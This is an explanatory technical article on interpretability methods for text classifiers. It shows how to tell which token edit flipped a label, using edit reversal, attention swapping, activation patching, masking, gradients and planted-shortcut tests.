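Pruthi and colleagues used gender words to assign the labels in the first task, so those words completely determined the correct label, and all three models concentrated their attention on them. In the reference letters, rank and percentile raised accuracy by only a few points and received little more attention than their share of the text. This fits the exception Jain and Wallace found for patients with diabetes, where the evidence seemed to be in a few tokens. If "£" alone separated spam from other messages in the training data, an ordinary filter would probably highlight it.

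A simple encoder also helps, because each of its vectors describes only one token. The comparison of encoders in the 2019 dispute suggested that attention weights agree better with other measures in that case. The simple model dropped to 50% without attention on gender words, which shows that no other vectors carried the information. A bright token in such a model is at least the right word to investigate, though its vector may still be short or support the other label. A pale token may still matter, since the same model could identify gender almost perfectly with only 3.4% of its attention on the words that gave the answer.

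## How to check which token drove the change

Someone with both versions of a message can find out which edit flipped the label without looking at a heatmap. They can undo the edits one at a time and record the classifier's spam probability each time.

### Undoing the edits

Suppose the sender changed two things in the prize message, typing "900 pound" for "£900" and ending with a full stop instead of an exclamation mark. That gives four versions to run. Here are invented spam probabilities for two filters:

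| Version | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "£900" and "!" (original) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "900 pound" and "!" | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| "£900" and "." | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| "900 pound" and "." (edited) | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In Filter 1, the label flips only when both edits are made. Restoring either the symbol or the exclamation mark brings back the spam label, and restoring the symbol raises the spam probability slightly more. In Filter 2, either edit alone is enough to flip the original message, so undoing just one hardly changes anything. Someone who only tested undoing each edit could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

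Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe the same flaw in tests that remove parts of an input. If either of two features is enough for a prediction, removing only one has no effect, so that feature looks useless. The remedy is to test each edit twice, by undoing it in the new text and by making it alone in the old text.

Keeping or undoing each of k edits gives 2^k versions of the text, or 32,768 for a film review with 15 replaced words. A faster method is to undo one edit at a time, restoring it only if the label flips back. Repeating this until no more edits can be undone without losing the flip leaves a set in which every edit is necessary, though other sets might flip the label too.

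A single edit can also combine several changes. The clumsy version "pound 900" puts the new word where the symbol was, so it separates the effect of the new word from the effect of moving the number. Deleting "£" without adding a word shows whether losing the symbol or adding "pound" had the larger effect.

### Exchanging attention weights between runs

Undoing an edit shows that it caused the flip, but not whether attention played any part. Testing that requires access to the model's internals. With pooling attention, one can run both texts, save both sets of attention weights, and then recompute each text's score with the other text's weights.

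Take a two-token message, "£ 500", which someone changes to "pounds 500". The original run gives the tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and polarity scores of 2 and −1. The edited run gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and polarity scores of 1 and −1. The four combinations produce these scores and spam probabilities:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 0.8 (0.69) | −0.1 (0.48) |
| New text | 0.2 (0.55) | −0.4 (0.40) |

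Applying the new text's attention weights to the old text flips its label, and applying the old weights to the new text restores the spam label, so the shift in attention mattered a great deal in this case. In Classifier A, the two sets of weights were identical, so swapping them would change nothing, and no part of the flip came from a change in attention.

Attention's share of the change depends on the order of the steps. Changing the attention weights lowers the score by 0.9 with the old text but by only 0.6 with the new text, out of a total drop of 1.2. So attention accounts for between half and three-quarters of the change.

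Researchers call this kind of calculation causal mediation analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used it to study gender bias in language models. It tested attention and individual neurons as possible mediators, which are intermediate steps through which an edit might act. The direct effect of an edit is the change in output when the text changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the text stays the same but the mediator takes its new value. Here the direct effect is −0.6 and the indirect effect is −0.9. They add up to −1.5 rather than the total effect of −1.2 because the two changes interact, so it would be a mistake to report them as percentages of the total.

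These exchanges are a fairer test of attention than Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights, because the model computed both sets of weights for real texts. But they still combine weights and vectors that never occur together in an ordinary run.

In a transformer, the result depends on how many layers the exchange covers. Exchanging only the last layer's weights counts the effect of any attention change in earlier layers as direct, because that change has already altered the vectors. Holding every head in every layer at its old weights avoids this. Exchanging only selected attention maps can still be informative. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), for example, exchanges the maps behind two points that a model generates for an image and checks whether the points also swap places.

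The method also needs each token in the old text to match one in the new text. In the earlier thumbs-up example, when the new weights are applied to the old text, the emoji can have the two words' combined weight of 0.28. When the old weights are applied to the new text, the emoji's 0.20 has to be split between the two words. An equal split is reasonable because the new run weighted them equally, but the result will depend on the split if their polarity scores differ. Self-attention is harder because each new token also needs its own row, and the old run has only one row for the emoji. Finding a replacement with the same number of tokens is usually easier.

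### Activation patching

Activation patching is a finer version of the same idea. It copies an internal vector from one run into the other. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". For the prize message, the three runs would be:

1. Run the original message and save the vector at every layer and position.
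2. Run the edited message and record its score.
3. Run the edited message again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.

If the score in the third run moves back towards the original, the copied vector carries information that distinguishes the two messages. Repeating the third run for other layers and positions shows which positions carry that information at each layer.

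In classifier C, the encoder copies information about "£" to the position of "win". The original message scores 0.35 and the edited one −0.25. Before the encoder, copying the original message's vector for "£" over the edited message's vector for "pounds" undoes the edit, so the score returns to 0.35. After the encoder, copying the vector at that position has no effect, but copying the one at "win" restores the score to 0.35. Patching at both stages therefore traces the flip from "£" to "win".

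The choice of the second text determines what patching can find. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses verb agreement as an example: patching between two sentences that differ only in grammatical number will reveal only the neurons for which number matters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task. If two messages differ only in that one has "£" where the other has "pounds", patching between them won't reveal the role of "prize", which is in both.

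According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a successful patch doesn't prove that the copied vector is the only cause, and a failed patch doesn't prove that the vector is irrelevant. For example, if two positions both carry the effect of the edit, repairing only one may leave the label flipped, as Filter 2 shows.

Effects can also be spread over many positions. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), patching two sets of tokens that had looked important recovered only 16.2% of the difference in output for one model and 19.3% for another. The paper matched positions in the model's response because the two prompts could differ in length. In a classifier such as BERT, the classification token can be matched in a similar way, because it comes first however long the text is.

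### Removing tokens from a single text

Often only one version of a text exists. The most direct way to find which token could flip its label is to remove or mask each token in turn. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example where this works well. A BERT classifier labelled a story about Venezuela preparing for a "recall vote" as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election", a trivial edit, changed the label to business news. So did replacing "vote" with a placeholder for unknown words. Someone with only the original story could therefore have found the vulnerable word by masking.

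Removing many tokens is much less reliable, because the classifier may never have seen anything like the text that remains. Crothers and colleagues masked the words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" in order of importance. The probability of a positive label fell from 99.1% to 71.7% after three words, but rose to 94.8% when placeholders had replaced every word except "words".

They then measured how much of a text they had to mask before the label flipped, counting texts that never flipped as fully masked. For classifiers that detect toxic Wikipedia comments, the average was 69.6% of the tokens with BERT and 88.2% with RoBERTa, although the two models had almost the same F1 score (90.3 and 90.7). RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

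This difference doesn't mean RoBERTa's explanations are worse. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic, so keeping the same label is arguably correct. Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use masking to compare explanations of the same model but shouldn't use it to rank different models by interpretability.

The problem is smaller when only one token goes missing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on altered texts:

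| Change to each text | Film reviews | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by likely words | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

LIME deletes half the tokens on average, so its explanations rest on much stranger texts than a leave-one-out score does. The small losses in the top row also mean that deleting one token rarely changes the label, so it is better to compare probabilities than to check only whether the label flips.

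Madsen and colleagues avoided the problem by training Steerling-8B on texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked, but most developers can't do this because their classifier is already trained.

### Replacing a token with likely words

Input marginalization tries to keep the text natural. It hides a token, asks BERT which words could fill the gap, and averages the classifier's output over those words, weighted by how likely BERT thinks they are:

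score = log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(Σ p(w) f(x with w)),

where f(x) is the classifier's probability for the original text, p(w) is the likelihood of word w, and log-odds(p) is log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Averaging over likely replacements can give a word that decides the label a score near zero, because the most likely replacement is often the word already there. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT fills the gap before "stone" with "stepping" 98% of the time. Suppose a classifier gave this review a 0.9 probability of being positive with "stepping" and 0.1 with any other word. The average would be 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, and the score for "stepping" would be 0.24. If deleting the word also lowered the probability to 0.1, the same formula would give 6.34.

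Pham and colleagues found that words BERT could guess from context still scored near zero after they randomised the classifier's final layer, so the scores couldn't have reflected how the classifier used those words. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% of the time in film reviews and 65% in reading comprehension.

An earlier paper had reported that input marginalization, which uses BERT to replace words, performed better than simply deleting them. Pham and colleagues attributed that result to the test, which also used BERT to replace the top-ranked words. When the test deleted those words instead, simple deletion performed better. To avoid favouring either method, they also removed the top 10% of words from all the reviews and trained new classifiers. Accuracy was 74.6% after removing the words picked by deletion, 76.2% after removing those picked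 by input marginalization, and 89.2% after removing random words. Both methods find important words, but the more natural replacements brought no improvement.

When the edit to a message is known, a single run with "pounds" shows what that word does, so averaging over likely words is unnecessary.

### Gradients and large changes

Gradient scores describe the effect of tiny changes, but replacing "£" with "pounds" may be a large one. Gradients can also nearly vanish when a model is confident. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99. This shrinks the gradients of all the tokens by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but their size is a poor guide to what a replacement would do.

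Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline b to the actual input x:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · average gradient at token i.

The baseline is usually a neutral input, such as a row of mask tokens. If both versions of the message have the same number of tokens, one can use the edited message as the baseline instead. Then x_i − b_i is zero for every unchanged token, and the scores divide the difference in output only among the edited tokens. This can help in choosing which of 15 edits to undo first, but with a single edit it adds nothing to running the classifier on both texts.

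### Tests with a planted answer

To test which method best identifies the decisive token, it helps to know in advance which token that is. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ensured this by planting new tokens in ordinary datasets. They copied some of the texts, inserted a token such as "#0" or "#1" at random, and set the label to match the token. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%.

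They then checked that the classifiers had learned to use the planted tokens. On test texts where only those tokens determined the label, the BERT and LSTM models were more than 99% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the classifiers' decisions on these texts.

In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on the order of two tokens. The scores below are for film review sentences, and give the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top:

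| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: two together | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: two together | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of vector) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

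The integrated gradients here start from mask tokens for BERT and from unknown-word placeholders for the LSTM.

No method was best in every case. The length of the gradient vector was almost perfect for BERT, but with the LSTM on longer toxic comments, the same method found a single planted token only 37% of the time. Small choices also mattered. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking its length, reduced the score for one token from 0.99 to about 0.4.

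LIME did better with BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word placeholder than with the mask token (0.88 against 0.62 for two tokens together). Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers had seen the placeholder, but not the mask, during training on the task. This supports Madsen and colleagues' requirement that training should prepare a model for the intervention.

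Zhou and colleagues tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues didn't, using a nearly trivial edit. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with pooling attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Changing every "the" in a review to "a" should therefore usually flip the decision, though it hardly alters what the review says about the beer.

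The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a heatmap would have been almost useless for finding the words that decided the label. Over 11 training runs, the articles' average share of the attention was 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

In a variant, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. These articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 points. One model attended almost exclusively to them, while others trained the same way did not.

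The test may somewhat underrate attention, because the LSTM could have attended to neighbouring words whose vectors contained the answer. Even then, the heatmap would be no more useful to a reader. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. For a spam filter, one could add "£" to random training messages, label those messages spam, and check how strongly the heatmap highlights the symbol.

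### Learning to turn attention into attribution

Attention weights can still be useful if a second model learns how to combine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a coefficient for each attention head and judged their method by how well it predicted the effects of removing text. They removed random sets of tokens or sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the probability of the model's original answer. They also measured how far that probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring items.

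On these measures, the learned scores consistently beat gradients and averaged attention, and matched methods that run new removals for each text. Once trained, the method took less than half the time of one ordinary run. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which makes the training easier to justify.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for images. It uses 1,152 attention features from a model with 32 layers of 36 heads to predict the effect of removing an image region.

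Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, adapted the idea to language models that classify by returning a probability for each option, without writing text. They removed each sentence or table row from a document and recorded the change in the probability of the chosen option. They then trained a linear model to predict these changes from each head's attention to that sentence or row, measured at the last position of the prompt and the positions just before it.

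The method added 2% to 7% to decision time, whereas leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long. For 20 of the 24 models, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as evidence more often than leave-one-out's was, across 3,279 questions.

That result concerns evidence for the right answer, which Cheng and colleagues were looking for, not what changed the model's output. The linear model learned from leave-one-out scores but agreed with people better than those scores did, so its rankings must differ from the measured effects of removing tokens.

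In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer to a financial question was correct, and replaced the correct value with a wrong one or with the letter x. The learned method still found the marked evidence, while the success of leave-one-out fell by 60% or more in some cases. The researchers count the learned method's consistency as robustness. But if the decision had come to depend on other sentences, a method that kept pointing to the same evidence would miss the change. The learned method also scores whole sentences, so it couldn't single out a "£".

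Learned attention scores are most useful for searching long texts or large numbers of messages for likely causes. When there are only a few candidate tokens, running the classifier on the altered text takes little compute and measures the effect directly.

### With only the heatmap and the classifier

Someone who can't see inside the model can still check a flip in six steps:

1. Run the original and edited messages separately, several times each, under identical settings, and record the probabilities.
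2. Undo each edit alone in the new message, and make each edit alone in the old one.
3. Delete the edited token from the original without replacing it. If the probability hardly moves, the new token did most of the work.
4. Delete the brightest token from the original. If this changes the probability less than deleting the edited token does, don't present the brightest token as the reason for the label.
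5. Make the same replacement in about twenty other messages. A shift in the same direction in most of them suggests that the classifier treats the two forms differently. A shift in only one message suggests that the surrounding words matter too.
6. Report the edit and both probabilities, for example "replacing '£' with 'pounds' lowered the spam probability from 0.66 to 0.40", and show the heatmap only alongside that sentence.
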